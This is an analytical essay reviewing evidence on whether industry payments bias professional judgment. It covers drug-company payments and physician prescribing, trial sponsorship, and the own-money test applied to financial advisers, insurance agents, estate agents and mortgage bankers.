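*Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies of payments and prescribing, which contained 101 separate analyses. In 89 of the analyses, payments were associated with more prescribing of the payer's drugs, more use of branded drugs or higher costs. No study had only null results. Reviewers have since turned to narrower fields. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026)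 covers chronic pain not caused by cancer.

Mitchell and colleagues think the association is probably causal because 25 studies found that larger or more frequent payments went with more prescribing, and nine found that the prescribing followed the payments. The first reason is weak. A company that targets promising customers will also buy the most promising ones more lunches, which would produce the same pattern even if lunches had no effect. The evidence on timing is stronger, but only nine studies looked at it. Mitchell and colleagues also rated 21 of the 36 studies as having a serious risk of bias, and agreement among studies adds less when most of them share a weakness.

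### Useful information and payments to experts

Defenders of the industry offer innocent explanations for the association. Physicians have little time to read about the new drugs that keep arriving, and a representative can explain one in five minutes over lunch, when the physician is free to listen. Companies also have good reason to hire the physicians who know a disease best as speakers and consultants, and those physicians prescribe more of the drugs for it because they treat many patients with it. MedicalBrief reports that some physicians regard the payments as a mark of their expertise and impact.

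The Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* adds two criticisms of the research. The first is that physicians who go to sales pitches may already want to change what they prescribe, so a change afterwards is neither surprising nor worrying. The second is that researchers have mostly studied situations in which promotion could only do harm. If they count only unnecessary prescriptions of expensive drugs, they will never find a patient who benefited because a representative mentioned a treatment the physician had overlooked.

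The review *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* describes how Sondergaard and colleagues followed general practitioners through successive visits from drug representatives. The first visit multiplied the odds of favouring the promoted drug by 2.39 and the second by a further 1.51, while the third made no detectable difference. Physicians who were learning about a new drug would respond this way, since they would have less to learn from each further visit. If each visit added to a feeling of obligation, we might expect the effect to keep growing. But repeated advertising can also lose its effect, and Sondergaard and colleagues could not rule out that representatives chose practices likely to adopt the drug anyway.

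*Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* reviews research on physicians who ask their hospital to add a drug to its approved list. Those who had received money from a drug company to do research or attend symposia asked for that company's drug more often, but there was no significant link with company-paid lunches or dinners. A researcher who has run trials of a drug may well have good reasons to want it. Small favours may matter more in a routine choice between two similar pills than in a formal request, which is deliberate and will be examined by colleagues.

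*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* shows most clearly why a correlation between payments and prescribing should not be read as an effect of the payments. The study matched physicians who received payments for long-acting insulin in 2016 with similar physicians who did not. In 2017 the paid physicians averaged 57.8 more insulin claims than the unpaid ones, but the gap had widened by only 2.4 claims since 2016, so most of it seems to have been there already. Earlier payments may have helped to create it, or the companies may have approached physicians who already prescribed a lot of insulin.

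Other findings fit the innocent explanation less well. Expertise can explain a consulting contract, but it doesn't explain a $20 meal well, and meals make up about 80% of the payments in the database. Also, if company contact works by informing physicians, it should mainly help drugs that are worth knowing about. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* covers 667,278 physicians and expensive drugs of uncertain benefit, including two combination pills whose only advantage may be convenience. Physicians with any industry payment were more likely to prescribe these drugs, and the link was stronger when the money came from the drug's own maker. Accurate information would hardly have given physicians a reason to choose these drugs over cheaper alternatives.

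Even this does not show whether the gifts or the prescribing came first. A physician who likes new branded drugs may both prescribe them and welcome the people who sell them. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* found that prescriptions cost an average of $114 for prescribers who took gifts worth less than $500 a year, compared with $85 for those who took none. The paper accepts that companies may have aimed their gifts at physicians who already prescribed expensive drugs, but argues that the result is the same because the gifts help to keep up the habit. That argument assumes the gifts affect prescribing, which is the point in dispute, since the physicians might have prescribed the same drugs without them.

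Comparing the same physician before and after a payment removes much of this difficulty. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020) make this comparison in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* and report that physicians prescribe more of the paying company's drug in the months just after a payment.

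## Do payments change judgment, or go to those who already agree?

Suppose a hundred physicians choose between two similar drugs. Fifty of them like drug A and give it to 60% of their patients, while the other fifty give it to 20%. The maker of drug A buys lunch only for the first fifty, and the lunches don't change what anyone prescribes. A researcher who compares the physicians who had lunch with those who didn't will still find a gap of 40 percentage points, due entirely to selection.

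A within-person comparison gets this case right. The researcher measures each physician's prescribing before and after the lunches, then subtracts the change among the physicians without lunch from the change among those with it:

(60% − 60%) − (20% − 20%) = 0

The starting levels drop out, however far apart they are. So does anything that moved both groups equally, such as a price cut.

The comparison can still mislead if the company times its lunches according to what a physician prescribes. A physician's use of drug A might climb from 20% in spring to 30% in summer and 40% in autumn because patients do well on it. Drug companies commonly monitor what physicians prescribe, as Carey and colleagues note, so a sales representative may spot the rise and bring lunch at the end of the summer. A researcher comparing autumn with summer would then attribute to the lunch a 10-point rise that would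 have happened anyway.

The spring figure is a problem because it shows that the rise began before the lunch. A researcher who subtracts the earlier trend will find no effect, but this assumes that the physician's use would have kept rising at the same pace. If it would have levelled off at 30% without the lunch, then the lunch added 10 points, and subtracting the trend wrongly removes them.

### Before and after a first payment

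Carey and colleagues compared how physicians prescribed before and after receiving payments, using 574 drugs that companies promoted to physicians between 2013 and 2015. They measured each physician's prescribing of a drug against that physician's own baseline for it, and adjusted for month-to-month changes in the drug's overall prescribing.

The study found clear evidence of selection. Physicians who would later receive a payment for a drug were already prescribing about 9% more of it than unpaid physicians, measured by cost. But in the year before the first recorded payment, the two groups' prescribing moved in parallel. Paid physicians' prescribing began to rise in the month of the payment. Over the first six months, the number of patients on the drug was 2.2% higher and spending on it was 5.2% higher. The effect on patient numbers faded within about a year. Spending rose by more than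 patient numbers because the effect came mainly from expensive drugs.

Payments of $20 or less had almost the same effect as payments in general. Physicians who received a first payment averaged 2.8 payments for the drug over the following year, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of one lunch. Most payments also came with a sales visit, and visits without food or money don't appear in the payment records. The number of patients on the drug was 1.8% higher over the first year, which is best read as the effect of a year's contact with the company.

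Prescribing trends were parallel before the visits, so it is unlikely that companies were simply targeting physicians whose prescribing was already rising. But some physicians may have decided to try a drug and then invited the representative to explain it. Their prescribing would start to rise in the month of the visit, just as if the visit had caused it.

A 2% rise is much smaller than the differences in many studies comparing paid and unpaid physicians at one point in time, but it can still be profitable. Carey and colleagues estimate very roughly that a company spends $596 on a physician's visits and meals over the year and receives about $3,051 in extra sales.

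### Places where lunches are rarer

Researchers can also look for payments that depend on something other than the physician. Some academic medical centres (hospitals attached to medical schools) restrict drug companies' contact with their staff, which also affects how often companies pay physicians who work nearby. Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Physician-Industry Interactions*, used this regional variation to study meals and prescriptions of statins, which lower cholesterol. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute, an estimated 59% of the cardiologists in the study received a meal in 2011 from Pfizer or AstraZeneca, which made the two main branded statins.

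The reasoning is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose 50% of cardiologists receive meals in a region with loose policies and 30% in a region with strict ones. If the promoted statin has 12% of the market in the first region and 10% in the second, the estimated effect of a meal is

(12% − 10%) ÷ (50% − 30%) = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points of market share for each cardiologist who receives one.

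Grennan and colleagues estimated that the average payment raised prescribing of the promoted drug by 73%. This estimate is valid only if the hospital policies affect nearby prescribing solely through the payments. Regions with strict medical centres may differ in other ways, for example because physicians there learn from academic colleagues who favour generics. The division also magnifies the effect of any such difference on the estimate. In the invented example, if one of the two points of market share has another cause, the true effect is 5 points instead of 10.

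Agha and Zeltzer, whose own study found increases of about 5%, think the 73% is so much larger because it reflects the cumulative relationship between company and physician. A physician who works where representatives rarely visit may have gone years without the lunches they provide. This explanation is plausible, and the studies also cover different drugs. But the estimates are too far apart to quote a single figure for "the effect of a payment".

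The statin study also shows that selection doesn't always work as in the opening example. According to Penn LDI, the increase came mainly from cardiologists who had prescribed the statin at low or moderate rates, which suggests that the companies aimed their meals at these doctors. *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, also reports that companies target physicians who respond strongly to payments.

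If the maker of drug A had bought lunch for the fifty physicians who prescribed it to 20% of their patients, and the lunches had raised this to 30%, a simple comparison would have shown these physicians prescribing it 30 points less than the others, who prescribed it to 60%. Selection can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Because companies choose which physicians to pay, an estimate that is accurate for those they chose may also be too high for the rest.

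### Colleagues who received nothing

A company chooses which physicians to pay, but it doesn't directly choose their colleagues. Agha and Zeltzer (2022) used this difference in *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks* to study the new anticoagulants (blood thinners) Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto. They counted two physicians as peers if the two had shared at least eleven Medicare patients in 2013, and followed prescriptions from 2014 to 2016.

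To promote each of these drugs, companies bought food for about a quarter of the physicians, with a median value of $13. They also paid about 0.3% of physicians to speak or consult. These speakers and consultants, mostly heart specialists with many colleagues, received an average of $38,261 each over three years.

| Event in a quarter | Extra patients on the drug per quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|
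| Physician receives food | 0.06 | 5% |
| Physician receives a speaking or consulting fee | 0.37 | 6% |
| Physician's peer receives such a fee | 0.02 | 1.8% |

(The patient counts come from a 40% sample of Medicare drug claims, so the full numbers are larger.)

The effect on each peer is small, but a paid physician had about 62 peers. Together they added roughly 1.2 patients, over three times as many as the paid physician did. Agha and Zeltzer estimate that all the payments raised prescriptions of the three drugs by 23% over three years, and that a quarter of the increase came through peers.

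Peers responded more strongly when they shared more patients with the paid physician. Working in the same group practice made little difference. Agha and Zeltzer infer that a family doctor sees patients return from the cardiologist with a prescription for the new drug and concludes that the drug is good. The peers were probably not seeking fees themselves, because family doctors almost never received one but responded about as strongly as cardiologists.

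Some of the increase may not reflect a change in judgment, because a family doctor who renews a cardiologist's prescription counts as prescribing the drug. Peers also started the drug in more patients who had taken no anticoagulant in the past year, but these patients account for only about a tenth of the total effect.

Timing is a bigger worry here than in Carey and colleagues' study, because paid physicians and their peers were already prescribing increasing amounts of these drugs before the first payment. Agha and Zeltzer subtracted this earlier trend and found that growth sped up after the payment. As in the opening example, the conclusion depends on what the trend would have been without the payment. The estimate for peers held up in several checks, including one that allowed each drug's growth to follow a different path in each region, so a local conference or advertising campaign is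 unlikely to explain it.

An unpaid physician who copies a paid colleague has no conflict of interest and nothing to rationalise. The company's payments to the colleague may still influence the physician's sincere judgment, and a patient who checks the payment database may find nothing under that physician's name.

### Which physicians respond

An average effect can hide large differences between physicians. In *The Cost of Influence*, Newham and Valente used machine learning to estimate how payments affected diabetes drug prescriptions for different kinds of physician. In a 2022 draft, they estimated that each dollar a physician received led to $30 of extra drug costs, because payments moved prescriptions towards brand-name drugs. The estimate in the published version (2024) is $23.

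Responses varied widely, and the main explanation in the draft was how much patients paid for their drugs themselves. Physicians may consider the patient's bill and be swayed more easily by promotion when the bill is small. But patients facing a large bill may also ask for a cheaper drug, in which case the difference reflects their judgment more than the physician's.

Machine learning can search many recorded traits for those that predict a strong response, but it can't adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a physician's private enthusiasm for a drug. It is therefore better at showing where payments and costs are correlated than at proving that the payments cause the costs. The cost per dollar also doesn't directly measure health, since a $23 increase could be waste or could pay for a better drug.

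### Whether patients were worse off

Payments can change prescriptions for the better. In one of two tests for harm, Carey and colleagues examined five drugs that lost patent protection, when physicians loyal to the company might have kept patients on the expensive brand. Paid physicians moved patients to the generic at least as quickly as unpaid ones did.

This is weaker evidence of loyalty to patients than it seems. Companies had mostly stopped paying physicians to promote these drugs by the time the generics arrived, and pharmacists can often substitute a generic without the physician. Carey and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Engelberg, Parsons and Tefft that reached the opposite conclusion. It used physicians' distance from drug companies' headquarters to predict payments, and found that payments shifted prescriptions from generics to brands.

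They also tested whether payments led physicians to choose less effective drugs. They used the medical literature to find the average effectiveness of each drug in three groups: statins, one class of blood pressure drugs, and newer antipsychotics. The average effectiveness of what physicians prescribed barely changed after a payment, and the data rule out a fall of more than 0.007 standard deviations. This is good evidence that payments don't push physicians towards clearly inferior drugs, although these averages can't show whether each drug went to the right patient. Effectiveness didn't improve either, which counts against the industry's claim that visits teach physicians which drugs work best.

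Agha and Zeltzer came closer to answering that question in a study of anticoagulants. These drugs prevent strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding, so physicians use scores to weigh the two risks. If sales visits taught physicians to follow the guidelines, patients at high risk of bleeding should have received fewer anticoagulants. Instead, food payments raised prescriptions by 1.7% among both high-risk and low-risk patients. Some of the extra patients may still have benefited, because only about half of the people meeting the treatment guidelines for one common heart condition were taking an anticoagulant.

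Results for cancer drugs look worse for the companies. In *Nothing for Something*, Carey, Daly and Li found that physicians prescribed 4% more of the promoted drug in the year after a payment and began treating patients with lower expected mortality. Spending rose, but patients did not live longer. Survival matters to patients, but it is a limited measure of benefit, because a drug can ease symptoms without extending life, and patients who were less likely to die had less room for their survival to improve.

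The statin research reached a more favourable conclusion only after the analysis changed. In the 2018 version, *Physician-Industry Interactions*, payments reduced the combined benefit to companies and patients unless they conveyed enough information or brought clinical gains that demand for the drug didn't reflect. In the 2025 version, Grennan and colleagues argue that high prices keep some patients off drugs that would help them, and that promotion raises prescribing towards the best level, at great financial cost. Whether patients gain overall depends on how many physicians were prescribing too little for other reasons, such as habit. They estimate this from clinical data and conclude that payments benefited consumers.

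That conclusion could hold for statins but not for cancer drugs. It also depends heavily on the estimate of under-prescribing, because the researchers themselves say payments could harm consumers if under-prescribing were rare. Payments raised spending in every drug market where it was measured. The studies agree much less about health, and the effect on patients seems to depend on whether the extra prescriptions went to people who needed them.

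### Whether physicians knew

Payment and prescribing records don't show what physicians believed, but the small size of the effect helps explain why honest physicians might deny it. Carey and colleagues used a 20% sample of Medicare patients with drug coverage, and they assume that such patients make up about 30% of the American prescription market. If physicians treat their other patients the same way, the 2.2% increase means that a physician with about 22 patients on a drug would have 22.5 after the payment. A physician could not notice a difference that small, even by checking the clinic's records. It is visible only when researchers average over hundreds of thousands of physicians.

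The timing is also consistent with influence that physicians don't notice. The effect of payments on prescribing faded within about a year for both the Medicare drugs and the cancer drugs. A physician who had learned that a drug was better would presumably keep prescribing it, so the payments seem more likely to have reminded physicians of a drug than to have lastingly changed their minds about it.

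Large fees are harder to interpret. Agha and Zeltzer point out that well-paid speakers may have strong incentives to keep prescribing a drug to maintain their relationship with its maker. A speaker who expects another $2,000 next quarter could do this deliberately. But the speaker could also sincerely admire the drug after spending many evenings explaining its merits to other physicians, much as the debaters came to believe the side they had to defend.

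Rewarding physicians for accuracy when they privately rate the drug would help to separate these possibilities. Researchers could also ask physicians how much payments had influenced them, but the effect on one physician is so small that researchers could check only the group's average estimate against the records.

### The same drugs tested under different sponsors

Physicians who refuse every lunch still rely on published drug trials, many of which are funded by drug companies. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) tested whether a trial's sponsor affects how effective a drug is reported to be. Companies might mainly sponsor trials of drugs that work well, so simply comparing sponsored and independent trials has the same weakness as comparing physicians who had lunch with those who didn't. Oostrom instead compared psychiatric trials that tested the same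 drugs against each other but had different sponsors. The drugs' true efficacy should be the same in both sets of trials, so it cancels out of the comparison, just as a physician's starting level does.

A drug appeared substantially more effective when its maker paid for the trial. ScienceBlog gives the example of trials comparing the antidepressant Effexor, made by Wyeth, with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. With so few trials in the second group, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to Wyeth about one time in eight. The broader result is more convincing because Oostrom's initial analysis covered 509 published trials.

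In these randomised, double-blind trials, neither the patients nor the researchers treating them knew who was taking which drug, so a researcher's hopes could not easily influence the ratings of individual patients. A sponsor can more easily influence the findings before the trial, by choosing the dose or the type of patient, and afterwards, by choosing what to publish.

Oostrom found that observable differences between the trials did not explain the gap, so there is little sign that the recorded design choices caused it. Sponsors could still have favoured their drugs through design choices that the records don't capture. Publication bias, the tendency for unfavourable results to stay unpublished, was important in explaining the gap.

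Suppose a company runs 20 trials comparing its drug with an equally good rival, and 10 favour its own drug by chance. If it publishes those 10 and only two of the others, its drug wins 10 of the 12 published trials. Each trial could be honest and carefully run, but the published literature as a whole is biased because the company has selected results rather than people. Oostrom suggests that pre-registration, which means publicly recording a trial before it starts, may help because others can then see which results are missing.

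Selective publication also weakens one of the reassuring findings about payments. Carey and colleagues took their measures of drug effectiveness from the medical literature, and they acknowledge that companies may have withheld unfavourable trials. If the companies that pay physicians also publish more selectively, their drugs will look better than they are, and a switch to a worse drug could look harmless.

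### Which design supports which claim

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paid and unpaid people compared at one time | Money and favourable judgments go together | Whether the money changed anything |
| The same people before and after payment, compared with unpaid people | Payment and the contact that came with it changed behaviour, if both groups were moving in parallel beforehand | Whether something else happened at the moment of payment |
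| Places where an outside rule makes payments rarer | Payments changed behaviour, if the rule had no other effect on it | The effect on people whose payments don't depend on the rule |
| Unpaid colleagues of paid people | Influence spreads beyond those who receive money | Whether colleagues were persuaded or merely followed |
| The same products tested under different sponsors | Sponsorship changes the published evidence | Whether any individual researcher was biased |
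| Health or guideline adherence after payment | Patients gained or lost on that measure | Effects on cost, side effects or anything else unmeasured |
| Private answers with a reward for accuracy | People believe what they say | Whether money caused the belief, unless researchers assigned it at random |

To show that money unconsciously biased a group of professionals, a study needs evidence that the payment changed what they did, and also that they believed their own judgment or underestimated the payment's influence. The prescribing studies provide only the first kind of evidence.

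## Financial advisers who buy what they sell

Financial advisers can invest their own savings in the same funds they recommend to clients. Economists have used this to run the own-money test on thousands of advisers at once, comparing what they buy for themselves with what they recommend. Prescription records don't allow this comparison for physicians, because they show only what physicians prescribe to patients.

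### How commissions pay an adviser

Many advisers charge clients no direct fee and earn commissions on the mutual funds they sell. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015), in *Costly Financial Advice*, describe the two most common arrangements in Canada, which differ in their sales charge, or "load".

With a back-end load fund, the client pays nothing at purchase, and the fund company immediately pays the adviser about 5% of the investment. It also pays the adviser a trailing commission, typically 0.5% a year, for as long as the client stays in the fund. A client who sells within seven years owes the fund company a deferred sales charge, which starts at about 5% and falls to zero in equal yearly steps. With a front-end load fund, the client pays the adviser a negotiable charge at purchase and can leave at any time. The fund company pays a higher trailing commission than on a back-end load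 fund, typically 1% a year.

A $10,000 investment in a back-end load fund therefore earns the adviser $500 at once and $50 a year, or $850 over seven years if its value doesn't change. The adviser passes about a fifth of this to the dealer, the firm under whose name the adviser works.

The client ultimately pays the commission, mostly through the management fee that the fund company deducts from the fund's value. An index fund, which holds the whole market, might charge 0.3%, or $30 a year on $10,000, which isn't enough to pay an adviser $50. An actively managed fund, whose managers pick investments to try to beat the market, might charge 2.4%, or $240 a year, which is enough to cover the commission. Commissions also reward frequent trading. If the adviser moves the client to another back-end load fund in the third year, the adviser earns another $500 and the client owes a charge of up to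 $357.

### What Canadian advisers bought for themselves

Advisers who recommended expensive funds only for the commission would presumably buy cheaper funds with their own savings. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, looked for this pattern in the records of two Canadian dealers from 1999 to 2013, which cover more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients. The advisers could recommend any mutual fund, and Canadian law did not require them to put clients' interests ahead of their own.

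About three-quarters of the advisers also kept a personal portfolio at their firm. Clients could see it only if the adviser showed them. The table uses figures from the 2018 draft of *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, which differ slightly from the published ones.

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assets in passive funds, such as index funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average rank of funds bought, by return over the past year | 60th percentile | 63rd percentile |
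| Yearly turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly management fee | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Yearly return relative to benchmark, after all fees and commissions | −3.2% | −3.0% |

The advisers made the same mistakes with their own money that critics accuse them of recommending to clients. They bought expensive funds that had recently done well, traded even more than their clients and almost never bought an index fund.

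The returns of about −3% a year are "net alphas", the difference between what investors earned and what a passive portfolio with similar risks would have earned. If that portfolio returned 7% a year, clients and advisers still earned about 4%. Over 20 years, $10,000 would grow to about $38,700 at 7% but only $21,900 at 4%. Fees account for most of the gap, since neither group's returns before fees differed statistically significantly from the benchmark.

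Advisers also earned commissions on their own purchases, so an expensive fund cost them less than it cost a client. This gave them some reason to buy the funds they sold. But the commissions added only about 0.66 percentage points a year to their returns, after other charges, and those returns still fell 3 points short of the benchmark.

Linnainmaa and colleagues tested whether clients resembled their advisers only because like-minded people found each other. They studied clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the industry. Most of these clients did not choose their new adviser, because the dealer usually transferred the whole client list to one person. Before the change, about 1% of a client's purchases coincided with purchases by the future adviser. Afterwards, the overlap rose more than fourfold, to nearly the level with the old adviser. Advisers therefore seem to influence what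 their clients buy.

### Advisers who had left the industry

An adviser might buy a bad fund in order to tell clients "I own this myself". Deliberately skewing advice this way would be costly, but it could be profitable for an adviser with a small portfolio and many clients.

The best check on this comes from more than 400 advisers who stopped advising and so no longer had clients to persuade. Nearly 90% kept a portfolio at their old firm. They kept buying actively managed funds with good recent returns, in the 58th percentile on average. The average management fee they paid fell by 0.14 percentage points, but only because they held more bonds. Their funds were as expensive as before compared with others of the same kind. They also traded more than they had during their careers, so neglected old investments probably don't explain the result.

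Two other results count against the idea that advisers bought bad funds to impress clients. Advisers whose own portfolios were large relative to their clients' had the most to lose from doing this, yet their portfolios resembled their clients' more closely than other advisers' did. The funds that advisers bought only for themselves also had higher fees and higher past returns than those they bought only for clients, and advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. An adviser trying to impress clients would have no reason to buy even worse funds that no client held.

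This is strong evidence that most of these advisers believed in the kind of fund they sold. On average they put only 1.2% of their assets in passive funds, so at most about one adviser in eighty can have held only passive funds. But the data covered only accounts at the adviser's own firm, so an adviser who kept index funds elsewhere would still appear to believe in what they sold. Some advisers had no portfolio at the firm, but this is less of a concern because they were mostly beginners. Among advisers who went on to have more than 50 clients, 91% had one.

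Advisers' investments also match their clients' less closely than "advisers buy what they sell" suggests. For about three-quarters of clients' purchases, the adviser neither held the fund nor bought it that month. Across the published paper's measures of trading behaviour, the correlation between advisers and their own clients is modest, ranging from 0.12 to 0.31. The two groups clearly favoured the same kind of fund, but this doesn't show that advisers would have followed every recommendation they made.

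The published paper discloses that five financial institutions gave data and C$55,000 in research support to the university where Previtero then worked. Linnainmaa was a partner at one investment manager and a consultant to another. The finding that advisers are sincere is more welcome to the industry than a finding that they are insincere would have been, but the paper also reports that their advice was bad.

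### Trades at the seven-year mark

*Costly Financial Advice*, the 2015 version of the study, used data from three dealers and gave more attention to conflicts of interest. It examined what happened when the deferred sales charge on a back-end load fund expired after seven years. The client can then leave the fund without a charge, and the adviser can earn more by moving the client's money than by leaving it there.

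In most months, clients sold about 1% to 2% of their remaining fund holdings. Sales of back-end load funds jumped at exactly 84 months, while front-end load funds had no such spike.

Most clients who sold at the seven-year mark neither took the cash nor changed their mix of investments, though either aim could have been a reason to wait and avoid the charge. Of those who sold, 88.5% put money into a new fund, compared with 70.9% in other months. Of those who bought a new fund, 87.6% chose one of the same type, compared with 37.5% in other months.

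The new fund was usually a front-end load fund, which raised the adviser's trailing commission on $10,000 from about $50 to $100 a year. The switch had no obvious benefit for the client, who was already free to leave the old fund, and it could create a tax bill if the money was held outside a retirement account. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that advisers sometimes made trades that benefited only themselves.

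An adviser who chases returns might sincerely prefer a similar fund with a better recent record, but this doesn't explain why so many advisers switched clients in the 84th month. The timing suggests they knew when a switch would pay. The own-money test can't detect this bias, because an adviser can believe in both the old fund and the new one and still switch the client for the commission.

Clients held 64% of their assets in back-end load funds, which lock investors in, while advisers held 46% of their own assets in them. The difference has an innocent explanation, since advisers don't have to pay the upfront charge on front-end load funds they buy for themselves.

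The 2015 version still concludes that beliefs mattered more than pay. Differences in advisers' compensation explained only 0.4% of the variation in how much clients chased returns. Adding the advisers' own return-chasing raised the explained share to 11.2%. As with the studies of audit fees, though, the comparison can't detect a bias that all the advisers shared.

### Where the mistaken beliefs came from

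An adviser's sincere belief in expensive funds is an unconscious financial bias only if the adviser's financial stake produced it. If the belief has another source, it is an ordinary mistake. The Canadian data offer some evidence about the source but do not establish it.

Dealers' hiring choices can't be the main reason the advisers believed in active management, because the advisers were franchisees. The dealers verified their licences but did not screen or hire them in the usual sense. But people who think investors can beat the market are more likely to become advisers in the first place, as Linnainmaa and colleagues point out in an April 2016 draft. Someone who thinks a handful of index funds is enough has little to sell and would find it hard to live on commissions.

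Dealers might also teach advisers to believe in the products that pay best. If so, advisers at one dealer should behave differently from advisers at another. Linnainmaa and colleagues found almost no such difference in a November 2016 draft. Clients' characteristics explained 1.0% of the variation in how much they chased returns. Adding the dealer's identity raised this to 1.1%, and adding the adviser's identity raised it to 16.5%. But the data covered only two dealers, and both may have taught the same thing.

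Linnainmaa and colleagues infer that firms may select advisers who already hold these beliefs but do not seem to instill them. Moral seduction theory would predict that pay shapes beliefs gradually, but in their 2018 draft the researchers followed advisers through their first ten years and found no trend in their return-chasing or fees. Some advisers were clients in the data before they began advising, and they already invested in much the same way. If anything, their return-chasing fell slightly when they started the job, from the 67th percentile to the 64th.

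This favours selection over the other two explanations, but less strongly than it first appears. The future advisers were clients of the firm, so an adviser had presumably recommended many of the funds they held. Some may have already worked there, for example as clerks. Their early portfolios may therefore reflect the industry's advice rather than a belief they brought to the job. Every adviser in the data also earned commissions, so the study has no group whose beliefs formed without that stake.

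The beliefs were also common in Canada, where index funds had only about 1.5% of the mutual fund market, compared with 9% in the United States. Advisers may have picked up the same views as everyone else. Since they guided much of the country's household investment, they probably also helped spread those views.

How to improve the advice depends on where advisers' beliefs come from. Australia and Britain have banned commissions, but an adviser who believed in expensive funds before earning any commissions might keep recommending those funds.

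### Mystery clients

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained actors with different portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that suited the adviser, such as chasing recent returns. Others, such as low-fee index funds or a large holding of one company's shares, ran against the adviser's interest.

The advisers failed to correct clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that earned them money. They encouraged return-chasing and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio.

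A client with low-cost index funds already has what most academic research recommends, so moving to costly funds harms that client. That advisers recommended the move also shows they weren't just giving in to what clients wanted. But the mystery clients couldn't observe what the advisers believed. The Canadian advisers would probably have given an index investor the same recommendation, and they would have believed it was good advice. The audit is therefore good evidence that the advice matched the advisers' pay, but weak evidence that they knew it was bad.

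### Insurance agents who avoided disclosure

Evidence from India points more strongly to commissions. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) studied how agents sell life insurance. According to IFMR LEAD, a research organisation, mystery shoppers completed 229 visits to agents in Ahmedabad and 594 in Chennai.

In the 2013 version, Anagol and colleagues report that agents overwhelmingly recommended products that were unsuitable and "strictly dominated". These products paid the agents high commissions. A product is dominated if something else the customer could buy is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Whole life insurance, for example, combines cover with saving. A customer can instead buy term insurance, which pays out only on a death within a fixed period, and save the difference in price. If this gives the same cover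 and leaves the customer with more savings, no preference about risk can justify the whole life policy.

Agents also went along with customers' mistaken beliefs, which may have been an easy way to close a sale. This suggests that an informed customer might have been given different advice by the same agent.

A rule change in India provided a better test. From 1 July 2010, the regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on life insurance linked to the stock market, according to *Insurance Agents* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2025). Agents responded by recommending other high-commission products that did not require disclosure.

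The rule did not make the market-linked policies worse for customers, so agents who had recommended them because they thought them best had no obvious reason to stop. The switch suggests that many agents were choosing products with their own pay in mind, and that they expected customers to object if they learned how large the commission was. An agent might also have wanted to avoid an awkward conversation about money without thinking the commission had ever influenced the advice. Even then, the recommendation depended on something other than the product's merits.

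Anagol and colleagues surveyed agents afterwards and attributed the poor advice to both the commissions and the agents' limited knowledge of the products. They did not report what the agents bought for their own families, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

The Indian and Canadian results are less contradictory than they look. Every year some actively managed funds beat the market, so an adviser who wants to believe in them can always find examples. A policy that does worse than a cheaper combination in every case is much harder to defend, at least for an agent who has done the calculation. Kunda's account would predict this difference, but the studies also differ in country, product and training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

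### Estate agents, pharmacists and securitisation managers

Other professionals do treat their own money differently. In a 2008 study that Linnainmaa and colleagues cite, Levitt and Syverson found that American estate agents left their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more. Suppose an agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price. Waiting for an offer $10,000 higher earns the agent $150 on a client's house but nearly the whole $10,000 on the agent's own. The agent might therefore advise the client to accept the first decent offer.

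This kind of mismatch shows that the advice depends on whose money is at stake, but not that the agent is lying. An agent who wants a quick sale may sincerely find an offer on a client's home attractive, but look at the same offer more carefully when selling their own family's home.

Experts who know that a cheap product is just as good tend to buy it. Bronnenberg and colleagues found in 2015 that pharmacists and chefs were more likely than other shoppers to choose store brands over more expensive national brands. If Canadian advisers had privately known that index funds usually do better, they should likewise have bought more of them for their own portfolios.

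Dvorak (2015), also cited by Linnainmaa and colleagues, found that consultants who design retirement plans offered their own employees plans similar to those they designed for clients. Where the plans differed, the funds that appeared only in the clients' plans were more expensive. The consultants seem to have believed in most of what they recommended while still charging clients more for some funds.

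Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) applied the own-money test to the American housing crash. Banks had packaged home loans into bonds and sold them to investors, a practice called securitisation. Many people later suspected that the bankers had known house prices would collapse and had sold the bonds anyway. If the bankers had known, we would expect them to have kept their own money out of housing.

Cheng and colleagues found that mid-level securitisation managers personally bought homes during the property boom of the mid-2000s. According to Linnainmaa and colleagues, the managers were optimistic about the housing market in the years before the financial crisis. Cheng and colleagues therefore argue that explanations of the crisis should include mistaken beliefs as well as bad incentives.

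Buying a house is a large enough commitment to be good evidence of what someone expects house prices to do, and few people would buy one just to make their employer's bonds look safe. But people also buy homes to live in, and well-paid bankers could afford them. A manager could be optimistic about house prices in general and still know that a particular bond contained bad loans. The evidence covers mid-level managers, and senior executives may have known more.

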